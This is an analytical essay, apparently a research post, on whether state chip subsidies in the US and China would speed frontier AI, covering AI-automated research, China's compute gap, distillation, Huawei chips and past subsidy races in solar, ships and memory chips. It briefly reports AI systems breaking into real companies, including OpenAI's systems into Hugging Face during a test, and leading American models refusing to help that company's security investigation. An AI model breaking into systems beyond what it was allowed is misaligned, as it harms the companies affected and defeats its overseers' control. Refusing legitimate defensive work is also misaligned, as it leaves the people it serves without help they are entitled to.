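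Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to faster progress. Three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which did not, allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers had been training them on. None of this rules out METR's explanation for Anthropic, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

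Google DeepMind gives compute a larger role. Its October 2026 safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of the company's AI research, but found no significant acceleration of that research as a whole. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant AI that helps engineers with parts of their work, which the October report also described.

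Data on everyday work inside AI companies suggest that AI agents still have trouble with real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those data with forecasts based on benchmarks. The forecasts implied that by September 2026 the best models could complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. In OpenAI's internal data, the figure was about 12 minutes, and in Google's it was about 9. Naam's critics point out that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to assume that agents can already replace researchers.

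AI progress has probably sped up at some leading developers without a matching increase in the growth of compute. It is much less clear how much of the speedup will last, or how much is due to AI agents.

### When AI-run research changes the value of compute

If AI agents took over all AI research, better software could run more and better agents, which would improve the software again. Some researchers call a rapid version of this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Whether one could happen without more chips depends largely on r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvements comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down because new ideas get harder to find more quickly than the agents improve.

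Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). These may be too high because compute was also growing when past efficiency gains were made. In Davidson's example, a threefold gain becomes 2.5-fold at constant compute, which would reduce r by about 17%. The range would then be 1.0 to 1.6, so even a small correction would bring the lowest estimate down to the threshold.

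Extra compute would save more time than the simple formula implies if AI agents did most of the research and more agents meant faster progress. The table shows how much time 25% more compute would save on an advance that would take two years with a developer's existing compute. The simple formula gives a saving of 1.9 months at fourfold annual growth.

| Effect of 25% more compute on the research | Time saved |
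|---|---|
| Research goes 25% faster | 4.8 months |
| Agents duplicate some work, so research goes 12% faster | 2.5 months |
| Research goes 25% faster, but three-quarters of the two years goes on steps that more compute cannot shorten | 1.2 months |

Those slow steps could include waiting for people to make decisions or collecting new data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and data among the possible bottlenecks, along with compute for experiments, for running agents and for training. A chip subsidy helps with the compute bottlenecks but not with labour or data. Better models could also reduce the human bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress as both letting each chip do more research and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

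Extra compute would speed up AI progress less if researchers found better methods very quickly without needing many more experiments. If methods improved 100-fold a year, 25% more compute would save only two weeks, because two weeks of research would bring the same gain as the extra chips.

Bao reported that at the same event as Sekhon, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba predicted recursive self-improvement by 2027 or 2028. If they are right, AI will start to run its own research before most chips from a newly subsidised fab arrive, which would be after 2030. Those chips could still affect how fast AI progresses afterwards. Only support that adds compute within a year or two, such as grid equipment for data centres that already have chips, could make AI start running its own research sooner.

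## Would Chinese subsidies push the frontier forward or only narrow the gap?

Chinese subsidies would mostly help Chinese developers catch up with what American models can already do. They could still speed up frontier AI if American companies adopted Chinese methods, or reacted to Chinese models by spending more or releasing sooner. There is some evidence that both have happened, but the effects look small so far.

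### How far behind China is

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much computing hardware the buildings could hold, then worked out which chips Huawei had available to fill them. They estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

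The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about as much compute as Horinger has now, so Horinger is about two years behind. The largest site's compute has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest site will have about 5 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 for Horinger by then, less than 3% as much.

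China as a whole is closer than that. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Figures from the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* imply a similar gap of about 6.4 times. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive.

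The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, while the AI Futures Project expects three to six months. According to Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026), the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it ranked third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. But models with similar test scores can still differ greatly in usefulness. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model six to nine months behind can complete tasks only about a third to a sixth as long.

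If compute grows fourfold a year, a sevenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 17 months, or about nine months if methods also improve threefold a year. Chinese models are no more than about nine months behind, so Chinese developers must be making up for some of their shortage of compute.

Part of the explanation may be that both countries divide their chips among many companies. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute, split equally among five developers, and China has one unit, split equally between two. Each American developer then has 1.4 units and each Chinese developer has 0.5, so the American has less than three times as much. Training one good model also takes far fewer chips than serving a whole economy. For this reason, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hurt China's AI industry as a whole more than they hurt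 any single training run.

### Where Chinese developers get their compute

Subsidies for Chinese fabs increase only part of the compute that Chinese developers use. The table compares the main sources, in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Rough capacity |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips sold by March 2026 | 0.9 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1 million |
| Foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent | 1 million |

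The Huawei figure comes from Cottier and Bye's sales numbers, counting the older 910B chip as half a 910C. The Nvidia figure is converted from an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole*, 2026). The rental estimate for 2026 comes from the South China Morning Post, as ServerNews reported. The table leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and the chips Nvidia sold to China legally, but it suggests that Chinese chips supply well under half of the total.

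A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 still depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. Some of the chip output that appears to result from Chinese subsidies therefore relied on Taiwanese and South Korean factories, and Huawei can't count on getting more from them.

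Chinese companies could now lose the computing capacity they rent abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so they need a licence to rent large amounts of such capacity if it is restricted. Existing customers will lose access if they don't have a licence by 17 February 2027. This is an interim final rule, so it applies while the department can still revise it (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*).

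Before the rule, ServerNews reported a forecast that rented capacity would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled. That is about a fifth of expected Chinese investment in computing infrastructure in 2026, although some of the contracts probably run for several years.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the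 frontier at release as before. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

Losing rented compute would make domestic chips more valuable to Chinese developers, but the subsidised chips would have to replace that compute before they added to the total. By the earlier estimate, China's draft data-centre plan would pay for about 1.3 million Chinese chips a year. If each does half the work of an H100, as the latest Huawei chip does, the plan would add 0.65 million H100-equivalents a year and take about a year and a half to replace the rented capacity.

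### Learning from American models

Chinese developers also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, such as answers to difficult questions or demonstrations of how to complete tasks. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 research papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into Chinese industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI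 models to produce training material in other languages.

These published examples are small and don't show how much distillation contributes to the best Chinese models. In September 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. One official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Neither side is neutral, because the US government was trying to restrict distillation and the developers would rather get credit for their own work.

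Distillation works only after someone else has built a stronger model. It can't reproduce everything that model can do, and it still requires powerful chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. As long as Chinese developers use their subsidised chips largely to learn from American models, those chips will narrow the gap without pushing the frontier forward.

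If American companies blocked distillation, Chinese developers would need more compute to find good training examples themselves. They might fall further behind at first, but more of their research would be original, and some of it could be new to American developers.

### What it costs to use Chinese chips

Chinese chips are least competitive in training, which matters most for making new models. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does three to five times as much work as Huawei's latest chip in inference, but eight to ten times as much in training the largest models. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest.

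Cunningham calculated that pretraining a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 of Huawei's latest chips, compared with about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The final run uses a fifth or less of such a project's compute. If it uses exactly a fifth, the whole project would take about eight months on the Huawei cluster and less than one on the Nvidia cluster.

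Training a model on Chinese chips is possible. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them without having to go back to an earlier version after a failure. But its engineers had to design the model around the chips' small memory and split the work across the chips in six ways. In tests, LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is well below the frontier.

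The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. Getting a training run to work on Huawei chips takes up time that engineers could spend improving the model. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new DeepSeek model.

Power is less of a handicap for Chinese chips than it used to be. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's new 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300 in inference, while the older 910C uses about three times as much. Training still takes much more power because it needs so many more Huawei chips than GB300s. Even if each Huawei chip used half as much power as a GB300, a Huawei cluster doing the same training work would use four to five times as much power in total as a GB300 cluster.

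A rule that makes Chinese developers buy domestic chips could widen the gap for a year or two while it helps Huawei. It would most hurt developers that could otherwise get Nvidia chips and those that want to train large models.

### What DeepSeek and Huawei gain from practice

The argument for accepting these costs is that developers and chipmakers improve with practice. DeepSeek is the best example. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which already handle a substantial share of its traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, users typically waited about a quarter of a second for an answer to begin.

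Huawei's chips are still much slower than the best alternatives. DeepSeek's figures, reported in 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), show that each one processed prompts at 33% of the speed of a rival platform and generated answers at 42%. A Huawei chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour, compared with 318.1 yuan for a chip on the other platform, according to 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026).

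That may be good enough. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, if the rival platform was the B300, Huawei's chip earned about three-quarters as much as Nvidia's per dollar of purchase price. But this comparison relies on results from DeepSeek's own carefully tuned system, and smaller companies would probably do worse.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes how each company has something the other needs. Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek cannot buy enough compute. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or perhaps 2027.

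Better software could add a lot of compute without any new fabs. Huawei has reported using about 30% of its chips' theoretical capacity in a large training run. If developers raised that to 40%, the same chips would do a third more work. Across all the Huawei chips sold by March 2026, this increase would be like adding 300,000 H100s.

Huawei's chips also help indirectly with training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. If DeepSeek runs its models for users on the Huawei chips, it can use more of its Nvidia chips for training. Cunningham believes DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

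### Do American companies learn from Chinese ones?

Chinese developers publish much more than their American rivals, so their discoveries can spread quickly. Anyone can download many of their best models and read papers on how the developers trained them. If American companies learned from a Chinese paper how to get the same results with 20% less compute, the effect on the frontier would be like giving them 25% more chips.

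The clearest example involves hardware. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). DeepSeek had found a bottleneck in how Nvidia's chips moved data and suggested design changes. If Nvidia adopted them, Chinese engineers improved the chips that American developers use. But this is one man's account of a visit, probably around the end of 2024, and it does not show how much the advice helped.

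Many people outside China also use Chinese models. At least 16 companies based elsewhere, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). After OpenAI's systems broke into the American company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team investigated with a Chinese model because the best American ones refused to help. But using Chinese models doesn't push the frontier forward unless people develop something better than the best American model with them.

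It is also unclear whether subsidies would lead to more discoveries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that the shortage of chips is one reason Chinese developers have concentrated on efficiency and other kinds of progress. Plentiful compute would weaken that incentive, but it would also let researchers test more ideas, and the best new methods often show their advantage only in large experiments. I expect the benefit of more experiments to outweigh the weaker incentive, but the evidence is inconclusive.

 

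### Do Chinese releases make American companies hurry?

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that cheaper methods would reduce demand for chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. Its next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but Altman had already said in December to expect it around then. OpenAI may have released other models earlier than planned, but probably by weeks at most.

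American companies raised their budgets after DeepSeek released R1, but the timing gives little reason to think that DeepSeek caused the increases. Four days after the release, Meta announced plans to invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and Google and Amazon announced large increases in early February. However, Microsoft had announced its $80 billion plan before the release, and all four companies were already spending more each year.

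In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, and Altman said the popularity of Chinese open models had been a factor in the decision. OpenAI's two models were weaker than the best ones it already sold, so they gave people more choice without advancing the frontier.

Events in the summer of 2026 also suggest that Chinese progress doesn't always make the US government hurry. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and an American export-control order then suspended access until 1 July. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out about two weeks after access resumed, but in early August the White House was still discussing a voluntary scheme that would give the government 30 days to examine new models before release, Cain reported. Officials were worried about AI systems that had broken into real companies.

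Chinese advances put pressure on American policy, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. The clearest result that year was the remote-access rule, though Bresnick notes that it was largely a response to a scandal involving the cloud company Megaspeed. Such a rule may slow Chinese developers, but it gives American developers more chips only if the rented capacity becomes available to them.

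Companies' statements to governments are weaker evidence. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic has argued that democracies could secure a commanding lead by 2028 if governments tightened controls on compute and acted against distillation. Both companies would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Their statements show that Chinese progress is useful in lobbying, but not that it changed what they built.

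American companies also compete with each other. In a submission on US policy, the think tank IFP (2025) described American developers as racing each other so intensely that a company that spent enough on security might fall behind. OpenAI has more reason to fear a better model from Anthropic or Google next month than one from China that may arrive half a year later.

Chinese competition could even slow the frontier by taking revenue from American developers. If American developers' compute is growing fourfold a year and cheap Chinese models reduced the amount they could afford by 5%, new abilities would arrive about two weeks later.

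### How far the frontier could move

As a rough estimate, suppose that half of the Huawei chips sold by March 2026 would not exist without state support. Chinese developers would then have about 15% less compute without the subsidies than the earlier table shows. If compute grows fourfold a year, the subsidies have brought Chinese models forward by about 1.4 months. If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, the same chips would bring them forward by about 2.3 months. The subsidies don't move the frontier in either case.

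Suppose that AI methods improve threefold a year and that Chinese developers contribute a tenth of that improvement through published work. This would save the leading American companies about 16 days a year. If subsidies increased the Chinese contribution by a fifth, the companies would save about three more days a year.

Pressure on American companies could matter more, because those companies spend so much. A 1% increase in the four biggest spenders' 2026 budgets would be about $7 billion. If all of it were spent on compute, it would bring the frontier forward by about three days, and a 5% increase would do so by about two weeks. But while chips are scarce, much of the money would go into higher prices.

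An increase of that size would be hard to detect, since the same companies may raise their investment by more than a third in 2027 anyway. The reaction could be much larger if a Chinese developer took the lead outright, which has not happened yet.

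## What earlier subsidy races did to technology

Earlier subsidy races affected technology in very different ways. European and Chinese subsidies made solar panels cheap years sooner. Chinese shipbuilding subsidies mostly moved orders from South Korea and Japan to China. Memory chip costs fell quickly as companies gained experience, but there is little sign that government programmes were the main reason. AI chips resemble solar panels in some ways, but solar panels needed more buyers, while AI chip makers in 2026 cannot meet demand.

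### Solar panels

In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Few people would have bought panels without it. By 2005 Germany had about 40% of the world's solar capacity, according to *Policy competition in clean technology* (2018). Chinese companies made only 7% of the world's solar cells that year.

Chinese cities then began to support manufacturers. Suntech opened its first factory in Wuxi in 2001 with $6 million from the local government, which took a 75% stake, according to *Trailing—or Governing the Market?* (Nahm, 2023). Companies like Suntech could buy complete production lines from Germany, Italy and the United States, so they did not have to invent the technology themselves. China's share of world solar cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, according to the American think tank ITIF (2020).

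The governments did respond to each other, though not by matching subsidies. Germany subsidised buyers of solar panels, while Chinese cities subsidised the manufacturers who supplied them. Chinese companies exported 90% of their output in 2009–10, according to CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. When European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, Beijing started subsidising solar power at home to save China's manufacturers.

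The United States responded mainly with tariffs until 2022, when it added tax credits for American-made solar panels. The tariffs slightly raised American panel production but greatly reduced the number of panels Americans installed, according to studies cited in *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025).

Between 2004 and 2019 the price of solar panels fell by 91% and the world's installed capacity grew 173-fold. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this was due to Chinese subsidies. It identifies 78 solar subsidies in 43 cities from a database of Chinese laws, and compares each of these cities with a weighted mix of unsubsidised cities whose solar industries had been developing similarly.

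Solar companies in the subsidising cities filed 64% more patents than they would have otherwise. The effect grew gradually and lasted at least 13 years. Subsidies for making panels worked much better than subsidies for installing them. Installation subsidies had no clear effect on local patents, probably because buyers could order panels from other cities.

When a city introduced a subsidy, solar companies in adjacent cities also filed about 45% more patents, according to later results from Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. This suggests that the subsidised city did not gain patents at its neighbours' expense, and that the spread of ideas outweighed any loss of business.

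Banares-Sanchez and colleagues then built a model of the whole Chinese solar industry, in which the subsidies account for about half of the fall in prices. If prices fell by the same percentage every year and the subsidies doubled that rate, then without them panels would have cost as much in 2019 as they actually did in about 2011. That is a gain of seven or eight years, far more than the weeks or months that extra compute seems likely to save in AI.

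Subsidies for buyers of solar panels in Germany and elsewhere also mattered. In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) modelled competition between 15 manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. He measured innovation by the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, because hidden subsidies can make a company's costs look lower without making its panels more efficient.

Without subsidies for buyers, people would have installed 78% less solar capacity in those years. The figure is 51% if the model assumes that manufacturers would have improved their panels just as quickly with fewer customers. German subsidies also encouraged innovation that led to more solar capacity, and 86% of that extra capacity was outside Germany.

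The German and Chinese effects overlap, so they can't be added together. European money brought Chinese factories far more customers than they would otherwise have had, and those factories let the money buy more panels.

Nahm and Steinfeld (2014), in *Scale-up Nation*, emphasise the skills of Chinese manufacturers rather than subsidies. They concluded from more than 100 interviews at 42 wind and solar companies that these companies had become unusually good at getting new products into mass production, partly by learning from foreign partners. Nahm later attributed the fall in the cost of solar power to better technology, larger factories and fierce competition between manufacturers with too much capacity.

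Interviews can show how companies learned, but not whether, without subsidies, they would have built enough factories to learn in. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that production subsidies also led to more patents on better manufacturing methods. Some of the public money therefore probably paid for the practice that made Chinese companies skilled.

The subsidies also did harm. Solar panels were the most heavily subsidised industrial product from 2005 to 2024, according to the OECD's *Subsidies and the solar panel industry* (2026). Manufacturers kept adding capacity regardless of demand, and in 2024 falling prices reduced their revenue and led to many job losses. Nahm cites an estimate that the world could make up to twice as many panels as it needed.

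Cheap panels may have slowed down research on better ones. New designs, such as cells that a factory could print on flexible sheets, have to compete with an established product whose price keeps falling. Gentile and colleagues found that non-Chinese companies more exposed to Chinese competition filed fewer solar patents. In their preliminary model, Chinese subsidies speed up solar power at first but may slow it down in the long run, because research moves from the more productive American industry to the less productive Chinese one. That result depends heavily on the assumption that Chinese research stays less productive.

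### Ships

Governments have competed over shipbuilding for more than a century. Japan overtook Europe after the Second World War with cheap loans and protection from imports, South Korea caught up with Japan by similar means, and China passed both in the 2000s. European governments subsidised their shipyards heavily in response to Japan, but the yards still lost business. The United States paid 30% to 50% of the cost of some ships until the 1980s, but its shipyards never became competitive in peacetime.

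China's support for shipbuilding was hard to measure because much of it came as cheap land, loans and steel. In *Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) estimated it from the shipyards' behaviour, assuming that a yard keeps building ships until the next one would cost more to build than it sells for.

Suppose a yard's first ship of the year costs $22 million to build, and each further ship costs $2 million more than the one before because the yard gets crowded. If ships sell for $30 million, the yard should build five. If it builds seven, the last one costs $34 million, so the yard is behaving as if it received a subsidy of about $4 million a ship.

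Barwick and colleagues estimated shipyards' real costs from the years before 2006, when China's main subsidy programme began. After that, Chinese yards built as many ships as if their costs had suddenly fallen by 13% to 20%. New technology is an unlikely explanation, because Japanese and South Korean yards showed no such change. The result also holds for older Chinese yards and for small cargo ships that Chinese yards already knew how to build.

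They estimated subsidies for new yards and equipment the same way, by comparing how many yards opened and how much yards invested with what would have been profitable without subsidies. The total came to $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue. More than two-thirds of it went to opening new yards.

The subsidies increased Chinese ship production. In the model, 143 shipbuilding companies started up with the subsidies, compared with 64 without them, and investment rose by 140%. But 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that other countries would have built, so only 30% of it added to world production. Chinese yards were also less efficient than the Japanese and South Korean yards that lost the orders.

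The 2008 financial crisis then cut demand for ships, and the many new yards made the glut worse. In 2009 the Chinese government stopped new companies from entering the industry. Over the long run, each dollar of subsidy added only 18 cents to Chinese shipbuilders' profits.

That looks much worse than the benefit of $1.65 to Chinese citizens that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate for each dollar of solar subsidy, but the shipbuilding figure leaves out the benefit to customers. The shipbuilding subsidies lowered freight rates by 6% for bulk cargo and 2% for containers. China may also have wanted shipyards for its navy, a benefit that neither profits nor freight rates would reflect.

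The shipbuilding subsidies seem to have done little for technology. China expanded most in the simplest ships, and Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that the industry as a whole got better at building them with experience.

The results were worse because China gave out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006–08, when the industry was close to full capacity and an extra ship was expensive to build. In the model, support for production and investment returns 38 cents per dollar in a boom and 70 cents in a slump, when yards and workers are idle. Choosing the recipients carefully helps about as much. Support returns 71 cents per dollar if only the most productive companies get it, and 37 cents if every company does.

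These estimates depend on the model. For example, if Chinese yards built more ships because they expected demand to keep growing, the estimates would overstate the subsidies.

### Memory chips

From 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on advanced chips. The government paid about 40% of the cost. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, and most American producers, including Intel, had stopped making it.

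The United States responded first with trade policy. A 1986 agreement set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, which made memory more expensive for American computer companies. Fourteen American chip companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987, and the federal government paid half of its annual budget of about $200 million.

Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared the spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies, and found that members spent about $300 million a year less on research and development than they would have otherwise. This suggests that members mainly saved money by sharing research instead of each doing the same work. They may have learned just as much while spending less, but the subsidy did not increase the total amount of research they paid for.

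The subsidies could also have lowered costs by giving companies more practice. This is called learning by doing, and it matters a great deal in chipmaking, because engineers gradually find out why some chips on a wafer fail. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM made between 1974 and 1992. The cost of a chip fell by about 20% each time a company doubled the total number it had ever made:

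cost = A × Q^(−0.32)

Q is the total number of chips made so far, and A is the cost of the first chip. The table shows what a subsidy for 7 million extra chips would do for three companies with different amounts of experience.

| Chips made before the subsidy | Chips made after it | Fall in cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 million | 49% |
| 10 million | 17 million | 16% |
| 100 million | 107 million | 2% |

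The same subsidy helps a beginner far more than it helps an experienced company. But the experienced company may still have lower costs, and the beginner might have made some of the subsidised chips later without help.

Companies also learned from one another. Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned about a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Japanese companies learned no faster than others. Experience with one generation of memory chips helped little in making the next, so a subsidised lead could disappear within a few years.

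If learning spreads across borders, a subsidy in one country also lowers costs in others. The subsidy is then less useful for beating a rival, but more likely to speed up technology worldwide.

Newer evidence supports this. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a learning rate of about 22% for contract chipmakers between 2004 and 2019, and found that much of the learning crossed borders. They think customers and equipment suppliers carry knowledge from one chipmaker to another. For example, TSMC and Samsung can both learn from solving a problem with the same ASML machine.

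But companies can choose not to share their technology, and governments can forbid it. Goldberg and colleagues found no country apart from the United States that had built a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology. They think this explains why China has not reached the frontier with policies similar to those of South Korea and Taiwan, which had better access to American technology.

The effects of the Japanese and American programmes themselves are harder to determine, because learning rates measure the effect of production, not policy. Barwick and colleagues describe a model by Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman of the rivalry over one generation of memory chips between 1978 and 1983. In the model, government support helped an industry grow, but the later gains did not cover the cost.

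### Do new industrial policies lead to more patents?

Solar panels, ships and memory chips are famous cases of subsidy partly because those industries grew so much. Studies covering many countries and industries avoid this selection bias. Baquié and colleagues compared industrial policies and patents in 177 countries and 31 manufacturing industries from 2009 to 2019. On average, new policies had no significant effect on the number of patents filed by domestic inventors within four years.

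Protectionist policies, including subsidies, led foreign inventors to file 1.4% more patents in the country that adopted them during the first two years. The effect then disappeared, so they were probably protecting inventions they already had instead of making new ones.

The two exceptions were policies for young industries and policies for low-carbon technology, which both led to more domestic patents. Solar panels belong to both groups, and Chinese AI chips belong to the first. But the result for young industries is less reliable, because the study's method worked poorly for them.

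The overall result is a good reason to doubt that a typical subsidy produces new technology quickly. It is weaker evidence about very large subsidies, because the data count policies without regard to their size. The data also leave out most local programmes, including the kind that helped to build China's solar industry. Four years may be too short to see the full effect, since the effect on Chinese solar patents took years to build up. Patents also miss much of what chipmakers learn, because a company that finds a way to get more good chips from a wafer often keeps the method secret.

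### Is AI compute more like solar panels or ships?

Solar subsidies worked so well partly because manufacturers needed customers in 2000 and Germany provided them. AI chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill, as shipbuilders did in 2007, so tax relief for data centres adds demand they don't need. A promise to buy chips during a slump would be much closer to the German policy, because it would let chipmakers keep building and learning.

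Solar manufacturers could also expand quickly. A new company could order a complete production line, and $6 million was enough to open a factory. But a new chip fab costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), and needs machines that only ASML makes. Subsidies are therefore unlikely to create hundreds of competing AI chipmakers. They did so in solar, and that competition was one of the main reasons panels became so cheap.

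The solar industry also had a supply problem, and its history suggests that the current memory shortage will end. Between 2010 and 2015, Chinese companies built so much capacity to make polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, that its price fell by more than 70%. If high-bandwidth memory made up two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components and its price fell by 70%, the components would become 47% cheaper. Buyers would save less if designers such as Nvidia kept some of the difference. Subsidies would cause only part of the fall, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are already expanding production with their own money.

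Learning by doing is as important for AI chips as it was for solar panels. The US think tank Employ America argues that chipmakers need to keep building new production lines to improve their methods. But most of the world's experience with advanced AI chips belongs to TSMC and the big memory companies, which would go on learning without subsidies. A subsidy would reduce costs most at Chinese companies that are just starting to make high-bandwidth memory.

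The biggest difference from solar may be that the Chinese and American chip markets are separate. German households could buy Chinese panels, so lower manufacturing costs in China soon made electricity cheaper in Germany. American developers do not train their models on Huawei chips, so cheaper Chinese chips would help them only indirectly. Those chips could still lower the price of AI in China and in any other country that buys them.

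Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe can still learn from one another because they share customers and suppliers. American subsidies for memory or packaging could therefore lower costs for the whole group, even if the new plants are in the United States. The benefit would probably be small at first, since the new plants would mostly use methods that engineers in Taiwan and South Korea already know.

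Solar subsidies also differ from AI chip subsidies because cheaper panels were themselves the goal, whereas cheaper chips are only one of the things developers need to make a better model.

The solar gains also took a long time to arrive. Germany passed its law in 2000, Chinese cities introduced most of their early production subsidies after 2007, and the largest benefits came in the 2010s. A chip subsidy that followed the same schedule from 2026 would have its largest effects in the late 2030s.
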